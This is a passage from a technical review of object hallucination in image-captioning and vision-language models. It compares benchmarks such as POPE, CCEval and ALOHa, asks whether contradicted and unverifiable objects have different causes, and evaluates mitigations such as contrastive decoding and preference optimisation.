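| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 69.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA | 68.7 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 99.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 98.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |

The scores fall when the absent objects are more plausible. Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 points for its CHAIR instance score across four caption requests. But a model that answers "yes" to everything gets an F1 of 66.7 however the question is worded. LLaVA's four scores ranged from 66.7 to 68.7, so they may have been stable only because it almost always said yes.

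There is better evidence that the models' answers agree with their captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects and mentioned only five of them in its captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 and mentioned none of them.

Still, a good POPE score doesn't guarantee good captions. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, Shikra had the best F1 of four models on the popular and adversarial questions, but hallucinations appeared in more of its detailed captions than in those of any other model. A model can apparently recognise that an object is absent when asked and still mention absent objects in a long description.

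POPE has since grown to 27,000 questions on images from three datasets (*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection*, 2025). Scores are now higher. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* reports average F1 scores of 87.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and 85.6% for InstructBLIP.

POPE has the same limit in handling intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination as the yes-or-no questions in VideoHallucer, since a model gets no credit for replying "I can't tell". The answer key lists "no" even for a knife hidden in a closed kitchen drawer. The adversarial questions may well include many such cases, since they ask about objects that usually appear with the visible ones.

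### Comparing captions of similar length

Zhai and colleagues kept the captions but tried to make them comparable. In their measure, CCEval, each model describes 100 images from another collection, Visual Genome, in detail. GPT-4 lists the objects in each caption and matches them with the annotated ones, treating "backpack" as a match for "bag", for example. Unmatched objects count as hallucinated. CCEval also reports coverage, caption length and the number of objects mentioned, so that a model can't look accurate just by writing little.

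The table shows how much this changed the results. "Hallucinated" is the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

| Model | CHAIR: hallucinated | CHAIR: words | CHAIR: objects | CCEval: hallucinated | CCEval: words | CCEval: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 108.4 | 8.0 |
| LLaVA-7B | 24.1 | 42.5 | 3.7 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 9.2 |
| Shikra-7B | 59.1 | 91.2 | 7.5 | 83.0 | 109.4 | 9.1 |
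| LLaVA-13B | 60.6 | 90.2 | 7.6 | 79.0 | 108.0 | 9.3 |

InstructBLIP appeared almost free of hallucination when it wrote two words per image. When its captions were as long as the other models', it hallucinated about as much as they did. The images and the matching method also changed, so length doesn't explain the whole increase, but a ranking based on the left half of the table probably means little. Coverage was between 30% and 34% for all four models.

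CCEval gives every model the same prompt to get captions of similar length, but it doesn't force the lengths to be equal. Zhai and colleagues suggest adjusting the prompt for models that behave differently.

Its instructions also tell GPT-4 to ignore objects in square brackets, which the paper's own captioner can use to mark objects it infers. The paper's score for such a model leaves bracketed objects out of the hallucination count but keeps them in the total number of objects. This gives an instance score of 14.0%, down from 25.3% for the original model. Leaving bracketed objects out of both numbers gives 17.1%, so part of the improvement comes from including guesses in the total that can't count as hallucinations.

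### Any object, and the word "possibly"

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed list with a language model. GPT-3.5 extracts the visible objects from the caption and from the reference captions, and an object detector adds those it finds in the image to the reference objects. A second program measures how similar in meaning the caption's objects are to the reference objects, then pairs them to maximize total similarity. Each object in the caption is scored from 0 to 1 by its similarity to its match. The caption gets the lowest of these scores, because one invented object is enough to make it wrong.

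This gives partial credit, so if the picture shows a dog, "wolf" is penalized less than "potato". But similarity of meaning doesn't indicate whether the image is enough to tell if an object is present. "Mirror" might score higher than "football" because people associate mirrors with dressers, even though the image contradicts both.

Petryk and colleagues tested *ALOHa* on 400 captions in which experts had marked the errors. In captions with an error, *ALOHa* correctly identified a wrong object 20.3% of the time, against 6.7% for CHAIR. Some of the errors were wrong verbs or relations, which neither measure covers. CHAIR did better on MSCOCO captions in which one of the 80 object categories had been swapped for another, identifying the wrong object 79% of the time, against 40% for *ALOHa*. On a similar test with NoCaps images, which show many other kinds of objects, *ALOHa* scored 45% and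 CHAIR 14%.

*ALOHa* also handles hedges, which CHAIR ignores. If a caption mentions "a fork or knife", only one of them has to match. If it says "there may be a Frisbee", GPT-3.5 marks the Frisbee as "possibly" there, and ALOHa removes it before scoring. So a caption that says there may be letters in the drawers would not lose points for the letters.

*ALOHa* ignores objects that a generated caption marks as uncertain. This is sensible when the image cannot settle whether the object is there, but it also means that "possibly a football on top of the chest" is not penalized, even though anyone looking at the photograph can see that it is wrong. *ALOHa* keeps uncertain objects from the reference captions, so if a human writer thinks there may be a Frisbee, a generated caption can present the Frisbee as certain and get full credit.

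### Two benchmarks from 2026

*HalDec-Bench*, by Saito and colleagues, contains human labels for individual sentences from ten captioning models. Its scores exclude sentences that annotators marked "unknown". In a check of 539 sentences, 97% of the labels were correct.

The benchmark also gives more recent error rates than CHAIR does. GPT-5 made errors in 6.5% of its sentences, Gemini 3 Pro in 7.6%, GPT-4o in 8.2% and ShareGPT, an open captioner from 2023, in 26.6%. ShareGPT wrote nearly twice as many sentences per image as GPT-5, and its captions averaged about 2.3 wrong sentences, compared with 0.3 for GPT-5. These errors include wrong colours, counts and positions as well as wrong objects.

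Leaving out the unknown sentences creates the same loophole that *ClaimDiff-RL* identifies. If a model with ten incorrect sentences in 100 replaced five of them with sentences nobody can check, its error rate would fall from 10% to 5.3%. Saito and colleagues also told the captioners, in two of their five instructions, to include only what is clearly visible or certain, which probably kept some guesses out of the captions.

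For *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini 3 Pro to describe only verifiable visual facts in 1,000 images. The captions average over 200 words. Annotators then corrected the errors while keeping the original sentence structure, and the words they changed were marked as hallucinations.

| Type of image (200 of each) | Captions with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Nature | 26% |
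| Charts | 41% |
| Computer screens | 68% |
| Film frames | 88% |
| Posters | 90% |

The nature figure fits *HalDec-Bench* fairly well. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about five sentences per image in that benchmark, and if each sentence had an independent 7.6% chance of being wrong, 33% of captions would contain an error. So even a captioner that gets few sentences wrong produces many captions that need correcting.

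Wang and colleagues then asked other models to find the wrong words. Qwen3.5-397B had the best F1 on the real errors, 0.13. It found about 16% of the wrong words, and about 15% of the words it marked were wrong. Errors that another model had planted in corrected captions were much easier to find, with a best F1 of 0.66. In one real case, Gemini 3 Pro listed the Safari icon in a Mac's dock (the row of icons on the screen) when it wasn't there, and most models missed the mistake. The icon is a contradicted object because the dock is in plain view, but Safari is so common in docks that the claim sounds right.

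The ten error types include number, colour, category and spatial relation, but none covers claims that the image neither confirms nor contradicts. The correction method also suits contradicted details better. An annotator can look at the picture and change "red" to "blue", but if a caption says a closed drawer contains letters, the picture doesn't show what should replace "letters".

### What separate scores would require

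Reporting the two errors separately takes only a small change to the formula:

$$C = \frac{\text{contradicted objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad\qquad U = \frac{\text{unverifiable objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

The four chest captions mention eight objects, of which two are contradicted and two unverifiable, so *C* and *U* are both 25%. They add up to the 50% that an open-list CHAIR gives. Of the earlier captioners, A would have a *C* nine times as high as B's.

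Deciding which count an object belongs in is the hard part, and it requires the visibility test described earlier, with one stated rule for captions that give no location. A prompt in *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) for checking whether an image contains a chair or a bench comes close to applying such a test. It lists objects that are tiny, blurry, cropped, hidden or "only probably present", but labels them "unsupported", the same as a plainly absent chair. A third label would keep these objects separate from absent ones.

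Hedged objects should be counted separately, so that a caption that says "possibly" about letters is still penalized for a football it states as fact. Coverage and caption length should be reported alongside the scores, because very short captions, such as InstructBLIP's two-word ones, can score well on hallucination simply by naming few objects.

A model could sort the hallucinated objects, but small models miss most plausible contradictions, so people would have to check at least a sample. The sample needn't be large. If captions mention about 7.5 recognised objects each and 10% of those are hallucinated, a standard CHAIR test on 500 images yields about 375 hallucinated objects. By sorting these by hand, people could estimate to within about five percentage points what share the images contradict, at least for the 80 object categories CHAIR recognises.

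## Do the two errors have different causes?

The two errors may have different causes. A captioner that puts a football on top of the chest either misread the picture or ignored it. Neither can explain the letters, because the picture doesn't show what is in the closed drawer. Contradicted objects would then come from misperception, or from a language prior strong enough to override what the model perceived. Unverifiable objects would come from training captions that say more than their pictures show, which teach the model to do the same.

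If that is right, a better vision encoder or a sharper image should reduce contradicted objects but have little effect on unverifiable ones. Removing unsupported content from the training captions should mainly reduce unverifiable objects. No published study seems to have counted both kinds of object while changing only one of these factors. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that a single cause can produce either error.

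### Words that the picture or the sentence would suggest

Rohrbach and colleagues built the two simple predictors behind the fork example to tell misperception from language priors. The image predictor uses the same visual features as the captioner and gives each MSCOCO category a probability. The language predictor learned from MSCOCO captions and ranks possible next words using only the words before them. For a wrong word *w* in a caption of image *I*, with *R*(*w*) as its rank in the language predictor's list, the scores are

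$$\text{image consistency} = P(w \mid I) \qquad\qquad \text{language consistency} = \frac{1}{R(w)}$$

The language predictor ranked "fork" first, so its language consistency is 1; "spoon", ranked second, would have scored one half. The image predictor's top guesses included a bowl but not a fork. The language predictor also ranked "bowl" third, so the two scores don't always indicate different causes.

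Rohrbach and colleagues then took a captioner called TopDown and removed its parts step by step. The full version named a hallucinated object in 10.8% of its captions. Replacing attention, which weights parts of the picture differently for each word, with a plain average raised the rate to 14.2%. Without the map of which features lie where in the picture, the rate reached 25.7%. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors tended to resemble the language predictor's rather than the image predictor's. As one captioner learned, its errors became less like the language predictor's and more like the image predictor's.

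Poor perception and a strong language prior are largely compatible explanations. When researchers damaged the visual side of the captioner, its errors became more like a language model's, presumably because it relied more on the surrounding words.

Language-like errors can also be either intrinsic or extrinsic. The word "kitchen" often came before an invented sink, and "sitting" or "top" before an invented dining table. The sink is unverifiable if the photograph leaves out part of the kitchen, while the table is contradicted if the photograph shows luggage standing on a bare floor. Both errors may have come from the same habit in the captioner, because the label depends only on what the photograph shows.

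### Changing the encoder, then the reward

Dai and colleagues varied the vision encoder but kept the design of the text generator the same. Region encoders pass on only the objects a detector has found, grid encoders use an older type of network that scans the whole picture, and patch encoders cut the picture into squares. The last two columns give the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object.

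| Encoder | Type | Parameters (millions) | MSCOCO | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD-RN101 | region | 45 | 15.9 | 49.0 |
| ResNeXt-152 | region | 60 | 12.9 | 41.1 |
| RN50×4 | grid | 83 | 19.1 | 49.9 |
| RN50×16 | grid | 160 | 15.8 | 45.2 |
| RN50×64 | grid | 401 | 13.2 | 36.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | patch | 84 | 17.9 | 46.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | patch | 82 | 14.7 | 42.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | patch | 290 | 11.6 | 33.5 |

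The cleanest comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which are almost the same size but divide the image into squares 32 and 16 pixels wide. Halving the width reduced hallucination on both sets of pictures, so some errors must come from information the encoder fails to pass on, which is how the hypothesis explains contradicted objects. But the drop could include unverifiable objects too, because a captioner that gets more information about the real scene has more to describe and may mention things outside it less often.

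Another experiment tested the effect of reinforcement learning, which developers often add after ordinary training to reward the model for captions that score well on CIDEr, the measure of similarity to reference captions. On NoCaps, this stage raised VinVL-Base's CIDEr score from 83.1 to 87.5, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 21.2% to 32.1%. On the more familiar MSCOCO pictures, that share rose only from 10.0% to 10.9%. For OFA-Large, a stronger model, the share rose from 10.2% to 12.4% on NoCaps and fell from 8.9% to 8.1% on MSCOCO.

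The photographs were the same before and after training with the reward, so VinVL-Base's extra errors came from what it learned to write during that training. Dai and colleagues suspect that the reward favours plausible phrases that resemble human captions but don't match the picture. CIDEr penalises a wrong object only indirectly, and a caption with enough correct words can still score well.

OFA-Large described "a dresser with a bunch of drawers on it" before the extra stage and added the mirror afterwards. VinVL-Base first described a green waste container with a face painted on it, which matches the human caption, but after the extra stage it described the face as a picture of a dog. The dog is a contradicted object, since the painting is in plain view, and the error appeared without any loss of picture quality. This fits the part of the hypothesis about language priors overriding the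 image, but nothing in the reward would confine such errors to the visible parts of a scene.

### What a person can see and the encoder can't

Zhai and colleagues tested the effect of sharpness directly by giving versions of LLaVA the same 100 photographs at three resolutions and asking for detailed captions. For the lowest resolution, they shrank each picture to 112 pixels across and enlarged it again to 224, so the encoder received an image of the usual size with less detail.

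| Pixels across | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | Objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 79% | 21.7% | 9.1 |
| 224 | 74% | 19.3% | 9.2 |
| 336 | 64% | 16.0% | 8.9 |

The number of objects hardly changed, so the improvement did not come simply from naming fewer objects. With only 100 captions per row, the five-point difference between 112 and 224 pixels could easily be due to chance. All the figures in the 112-pixel row also appear in another table in the paper as results for a smaller model at 224 pixels, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The improvement from 224 to 336 pixels doesn't depend on the 112-pixel row.

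Some objects, like the coin in the earlier photograph of a square, can be checked by a person but not by the model. In the full-size photograph, a football would span 44 pixels, so a viewer can see that none is there. When the photograph is shrunk to 224 pixels, a football would span about two and a half pixels, well inside a single patch of 14 by 14. The encoder may be unable to tell it from a dark paving stone.

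| Object named in the caption | Person looking at the photograph | Model working from 224 pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football on top of the chest | can see it isn't there | probably has enough detail to tell | contradicted |
| Football in the square | can see it isn't there | can't tell | contradicted |
| Letters in a closed drawer | can't tell | can't tell | unverifiable |

The two footballs have the same label, but the cause of the football in the square is more like the cause of the error with the letters. In both cases the model lacked the evidence and guessed. A higher resolution would supply the missing evidence about the square but not about the drawer, so the two errors can need different remedies even when the model made them in the same way.

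### Training captions that say more than the model sees

When Zhai and colleagues increased LLaVA's instruction data from 80,000 to 158,000 examples, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 72% to 82%, while the number of objects per caption stayed at about nine. Enlarging the language model from 7 to 13 and then 33 billion parameters made little difference (82%, 79% and 82%).

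Zhai and colleagues traced the problem to the training captions. GPT-4 wrote these without seeing the pictures, working from MSCOCO's labels and short captions, and was told to include every labelled object. The researchers found that GPT-4 added no objects of its own, but some of the labelled objects were hard for people to see, such as tiny remote controls near a wall or people behind a train window. They suggest that when the encoder can't find such an object, the model links the word to other words instead of to anything in the picture. For example, it might learn that captions about trains mention people. It would then mention people as readily for an empty train in full view as for one with dark windows, and so produce both kinds of error.

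Human captions can also go beyond the picture by stating things nobody could see in it, such as the unwarranted inferences that van Miltenburg found in Flickr30K. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* suggests that collecting several captions per picture dilutes the extreme cases, such as the remark about the airline stewards, but leaves open what to do about common speculation. Training can't dilute a guess that most writers share, because the model learns to match their captions. If four writers in five call any woman with a baby the mother, the model usually will too.

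This is the best support for the idea that unverifiable content comes from the training text, though the inferences are about who people are rather than which objects are out of view.

The nearest thing to a test by kind of error comes from Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*. They cut training captions down to what a particular model could perceive, as follows:

1. A language model turns each detailed caption into questions, such as how many limousines stand under a monorail track.
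2. The captioning model answers each question several times from the picture.
3. If more than 20% of its answers to a question are wrong, the detail counts as unknown to the model.
4. Gemini rewrites the caption without the unknown details. In their example, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles".

They trained three small models on the original captions and on the trimmed ones, then split the models' new captions into single claims. Gemini judged whether a detailed human description of the picture supported each claim, contradicted it or left it open (neutral). The table gives the percentages of contradicted and neutral claims, first for training on the original captions and then for training on the trimmed ones. The neutral percentage is 100 minus the supported and contradicted percentages.

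| Model and source of training captions | Contradicted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, Gemini | 38.9 → 32.4 | 13.2 → 12.4 |
| TinyLLaVA, Gemini | 38.1 → 22.9 | 26.8 → 29.0 |
| LLaVA-7B, Gemini | 39.1 → 31.0 | 13.6 → 10.6 |
| PaliGemma, human | 41.6 → 38.3 | 11.7 → 12.3 |
| TinyLLaVA, human | 53.0 → 42.6 | 15.1 → 10.5 |
| LLaVA-7B, human | 47.2 → 33.7 | 13.4 → 9.4 |

Under the hypothesis, changing the training text should mainly reduce neutral claims. But contradicted claims fell in all six comparisons, while neutral claims fell in four and rose in two. In the three comparisons where neutral claims fell most, they fell by about the same proportion as contradicted claims or by more, so trimming evidently reduces both kinds, at least some of the time.

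The limousines are in plain view, so a person could check everything in the original caption, but it includes details the model can't perceive. A model trained to count limousines it can't make out will give wrong numbers, which the picture contradicts. Captions with details that aren't in the picture at all might have a different effect, but Yanuka and colleagues did not test those separately.

Their neutral class is also only a rough stand-in for unverifiable content. A claim can be neutral because the written description left out something visible, and the claims include colours and counts as well as objects. People judged a sample of claims against the pictures themselves, and the share they called contradicted also fell in all six comparisons, but they had no neutral label. Trimming also shortened most of the captions, from 109 words to 55 for LLaVA-7B with human captions.

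### Why errors gather late in captions

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. In the nine-word captions that Rohrbach and colleagues studied, they appeared, on average, at the sixth word. Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, found the same tendency in 16,000 longer captions by InstructBLIP. Annotators had labelled passages of these captions as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (interpretation beyond the visible evidence) or unsure. "Unsure" is close to "unverifiable", but it records the annotator's confidence, and the study explains late errors in general without separating intrinsic from extrinsic ones.

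One explanation is a snowball effect, in which an early mistake prompts related ones. Rohrbach and colleagues saw signs of this when they blocked TopDown from naming absent objects. After the unblocked version named an absent object, the two versions' next words differed 47.3% of the time. In some captions, an invented cat led to an invented chair. The other explanation is a learned template. LLaVA-1.5 often opens with "This image features" and starts a later paragraph with "In addition to", and a simple picture may not contain enough to fill that paragraph.

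*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* suggests a third explanation. Models usually describe large, obvious objects first and leave small, difficult ones for the end. When the researchers told LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with the least obvious things, hallucinations appeared earlier in the caption. Late errors may therefore come partly from perception, and not only from a language prior that grows stronger as the text gets longer.

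The same study shows that a good detector may reveal little about causes. Across six open models, an object's position relative to the caption's length, which can be measured without the picture, had an average AUROC of 80.5%, compared with 81.3% for the best of seven published detection methods. Two of those methods measure how much the model attends to the image or to its own earlier words. For the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, these two worked nearly as well when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank one.

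### Looking for the cause inside the model

In that study, the Princeton researchers also sorted hallucinations by source. They replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, kept the caption up to the hallucinated word, and checked whether the model still predicted that word. If it did, they called the hallucination language-based. If not, they called it image-sensitive, a group that may include language errors that the picture also influenced.

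This test separates causes better than the earlier scores do, but its groups don't match the two errors. If a model given a grey image and the words "a chest of drawers with a" predicts "mirror", and the original photograph rules out a mirror, the error would be language-based and contradicted. A candle inferred from the glow in a pumpkin could be image-sensitive, because the model might not mention it without the glow, but still unverifiable. The words given with the grey image also carry information from the photograph, since the model wrote "drawers" after seeing the drawers.

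Sun and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about objects it had just named in 500 captions. In about 10% of cases it answered that the object wasn't in the image, and the output of object detectors usually matched this answer better than the caption. In some of these cases, the model probably had evidence that the object was absent but named it anyway because of its language prior. But "no" is also the expected answer for objects the image can't verify, such as letters in a closed drawer, so the 10% may include some of those.

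They also ran a caption through the model again without its image, and the probabilities of many words hardly changed. Words at the start of a sentence depended more on the image than later words did. The test covered only one caption, and words such as "of" and "the" would be predictable even without an image.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Lie*, try to locate the stage at which a model fails. They have it write down its visual evidence before it answers a question. In one case a model called Idefics2 wrote that a motorcycle was parked in the picture, which was false, and then answered that there was no motorcycle, which was right. A score of the final answer alone would have missed both faults. Their measure of the conflict is

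$$S = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{evidence}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{evidence})$$

If the written evidence makes "no" 30% likely and adding the image makes it 90% likely, *S* is about 1.1 (using natural logarithms). The image is then influencing the answer in a way the written evidence doesn't explain.

Their measure of unstable perception is less direct, because it compares the probabilities of words expressing certainty and doubt. A model that misreads a picture with complete confidence would look stable. Xiong and colleagues worked mainly with yes-or-no questions, and they separate perception from inference rather than contradicted objects from unverifiable ones.

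*The Map of Misbelief* traces "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations to different attention patterns. But it studies language models without images and uses "extrinsic" in a different sense, so its result doesn't apply to object hallucination in image captions.

### An experiment that would separate them

None of these studies separates causes by kind of error. A fairly simple experiment could, using pairs of photographs. One would show a chest of drawers with its top drawer closed, and the other the same drawer open and empty. A caption that mentions letters in that drawer would be unverifiable from the first photograph and contradicted by the second. Researchers could give a captioner the same opening words for both, such as "a chest of drawers with a drawer full of", and measure the probability it assigns to "letters" as the next word.

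If the probability is the same for both pictures, the model is not using the visual evidence, and one language prior produces both errors. If it drops sharply for the open drawer, the model uses the evidence when it is available. The researchers could then blur the picture of the open drawer. If the probability rose back towards the closed-drawer level, that would show that poor resolution affects the model in the same way as a closed drawer.

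To test the role of training text, researchers would train two copies of the captioner, one on ordinary captions and one on captions that mention only objects that can be confirmed from the pictures. The hypothesis predicts that the second copy would name letters less often than the first for the closed drawer, and about as often as the first for the open one. If it named letters less often for both, the training text would be a shared cause. The experiment would need many pairs of pictures with different containers and contents, because a single chest might be unusual. The captions in the two training sets would also need to be equally long, or the second copy might improve only because it had learned to write less.

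## Correcting objects that the image contradicts

When a caption wrongly puts a football on top of the chest, the photograph contains the evidence needed to correct it. The model has to detect that evidence and then use it when writing the caption. A sharper image can help with detection, as the resolution tests suggested, while the methods below mostly try to help the model use what it detects. These methods should in principle do little about unverifiable objects such as the letters, but some of them probably remove both kinds of object, and we can't tell in what proportion from the published scores.

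### A fork playing with a dog

Captioners trained on MSCOCO learn that beaches go with surfboards and frisbees, and may then add one to an empty beach. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tried to break such habits by filling the training captions with unlikely pairs of objects:

1. The captioner gets a list of the objects in the picture as extra input. In training the list comes from human annotations, and in testing from an object detector.
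2. A program strips adjectives from the caption's objects, so "a small black cat" becomes "a cat". Otherwise the next step could produce a small black elephant.
3. The program swaps one object for another in both the caption and the list, but leaves the photograph alone. "A person is playing with a dog" becomes "a fork is playing with a dog".
4. The new object is either a random one or one that rarely appears with the object that stays. In the most successful version, the program also updates its counts after every swap, so that no new habit forms.
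5. A coin toss decides whether the captioner trains on the original caption or the altered one.

The table gives the percentage of MSCOCO test captions with a hallucinated object, for two captioners and the version that updates its counts. In the last column, human annotations replace the detector's list.

| Captioner | Original | With object list | With list and swaps | With perfect list and swaps |
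|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 10.1 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| AoA | 9.1 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. For UpDown, the list accounts for 3.7 of the 4.2 points and the swaps for the other 0.5. The swaps also don't seem to have made the captioner rely more on the image. When Biten and colleagues removed the list and left only the visual features, UpDown hallucinated in 9.8% of captions if it had trained with swaps and in 9.2% if it hadn't. This makes sense because an altered caption agrees with the list and contradicts the photograph, so the captioner learns to rely on the detector.

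A good detector reports neither a football on the chest nor letters in the drawer, so a captioner that follows its list should avoid both. CHAIR would not distinguish between the two improvements. Biten and colleagues did not measure coverage, but UpDown's CIDEr score rose from 108.4 to 110.7, so its captions probably didn't lose much content.

Dai and colleagues targeted the same habits by hiding the words a model learns them from. Their method, object-masked language modelling (ObjMLM), is used in pretraining, before the model learns to write captions for MSCOCO. It blanks out every word in a training text that is on a list of object categories, and the model has to fill the blanks using the picture and the remaining words. If the text mentions broccoli and a fork, both are blanked out, so the model can't guess the fork from the word "broccoli".

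With three million image-text pairs for pretraining, ObjMLM reduced the share of MSCOCO captions with a hallucinated object from 10.9% to 9.0%. This relative reduction of 17.4% is the paper's headline figure. On NoCaps the share fell from 14.5% to 13.1%, or by about 10%. With a different pretraining set, the reductions were only about 6% on both collections. The usual practice of blanking out a random 15% of words gave a reduction of 1.7%, so it matters which words are blanked out.

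ObjMLM masks object words whether or not the image shows the object. If a text mentions a sink outside the frame, the model still learns to predict the word "sink". ObjMLM should therefore help more with contradicted objects than with unverifiable ones, but Dai and colleagues report only CHAIR, which can't confirm this. They also give no coverage figure for ObjMLM, though CIDEr rose slightly.

### Subtracting the model's habits

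Both of these methods require training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, proposed a remedy that works on a finished model. They had noticed that noise in a picture brings out a model's habits. Given a photograph of a black banana, a model leaned more towards "yellow" and "green" as the noise increased. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) uses the noisy picture to estimate what the model would write from habit, and subtracts it:

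1. The model scores every possible next word using the clean picture. Call a word's score *c*(*w*).
2. It scores the words again using a copy of the picture covered in random noise, which gives *d*(*w*).
3. VCD combines the two scores, with α setting the strength of the subtraction:

$$s(w) = (1+\alpha)\,c(w) - \alpha\,d(w)$$

4. It discards any word whose probability with the clean picture is less than a tenth of the likeliest word's. This cutoff prevents the subtraction from promoting nonsense.
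5. It turns the remaining scores into probabilities and draws the next word at random, favouring likely ones.

Leng and colleagues set α to 1, which doubles the clean score and subtracts the noisy one. In an example with invented scores, the caption so far is "a chest of drawers with a", the object on top is a box, and there are only two candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Clean picture | Noisy picture | Combined score |
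|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| box | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The subtraction lowers the probability of "mirror" from 55% with the clean picture alone to 25%. "Box" becomes more likely because its score depended on the picture, while "mirror" scored almost as well without it.

Suppose the caption continues with "a drawer full of", and the clean scores are 2.0 for "letters" and 1.8 for "socks". The drawer is closed, so its contents aren't visible even in the clean image. Adding noise should therefore barely change the scores, and the combined scores stay at about 2.0 and 1.8. VCD is one of the few methods whose design predicts a difference between the two errors. It should correct the mirror but not the letters, at least when no visible object competes for the same place in the sentence.

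Leng and colleagues tested VCD mainly with yes-or-no questions. On POPE's adversarial questions about MSCOCO pictures, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 77.6 to 81.3 because the model recognised many more of the objects that were present. But the published precision and recall imply that the share of absent objects it wrongly identified as present also rose, from 15% to about 22%. With InstructBLIP, VCD reduced this error as intended, from about 27% to 20%.

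The results are worse for captions. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared VCD with simpler ways of choosing words, including greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word. They also tested SID, a later method that replaces the noisy picture with the least informative pieces of the clean one. The figures are percentages of captions with a hallucinated object.

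| Way of choosing words | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Random draw with the cutoff only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding beat both methods on all three models, and it requires no extra computation. The cutoff without any subtraction also beat VCD on all three. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's subtraction with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 51.4%, better than with VCD's own subtraction. The subtraction raised the scores of 66.5% of the hallucinated object words that LLaVA-1.5 wrote and 61.1% of the real ones, so it doesn't single out hallucinated objects. These results don't show whether it affects contradicted objects differently from unverifiable ones, as the drawer example predicts,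 because the labels come from MSCOCO's annotations and don't separate the two.

Some of VCD's successors do better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, report how often a model said yes to objects that were absent and to objects that were there:

| Method | Yes to absent objects | Yes to present objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 74.4% |
| VCD | 10.4% | 76.6% |
| SID | 8.9% | 78.3% |
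| ICD (contrasts a normal instruction with a misleading one) | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| AvisC (alters the visual input according to the model's attention) | 7.0% | 76.0% |

Only AvisC improved on both counts, yet SID had the highest overall accuracy, 84.7% against 84.5%, so ranking by accuracy would have put the method that made more false claims first. The *CONCOR* benchmark itself offers five objects for each of 2,000 MSCOCO pictures and measures whether the subtraction favours the annotated ones, rather than using yes-or-no answers. Some methods consistently favoured the annotated objects, while others made strong corrections in both the right and wrong directions. But like CHAIR, the benchmark treats any object without an annotation as hallucinated.

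Work on the idea continues. *Mask What Matters* (2026) aligns the distortion with the objects in the picture, and *Beyond Logits* (2026) moves the contrast from the word scores into the model's attention. Given the results of Bendre and colleagues, any new version's gains mean little unless it beats greedy decoding.

### Fewer errors and fewer objects

Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, reduces hallucination much more, but it also reduces coverage. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) used 500 MSCOCO pictures to examine four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained this way.

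| Model | Object mentions that are hallucinated | Coverage | Different objects per caption | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |

RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but named a third fewer objects. Comparing captions of equal length would not account for this difference, so Lee compared the models at equal coverage. The original model ends a caption when an end marker gets the highest score. Lee added a constant to that score to make the model stop sooner, and raised the constant until the model covered no more objects than RLAIF-V.

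Stopping captions early cut the original model's hallucination rate from 14.4% to about 7.6% at RLAIF-V's level of coverage. This matched 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement without any training or better use of the image. The remaining four to five percentage points are a fairer estimate of what RLAIF-V's training achieved. Across two image sets, early stopping reproduced between 58% and 86% of the gains of RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

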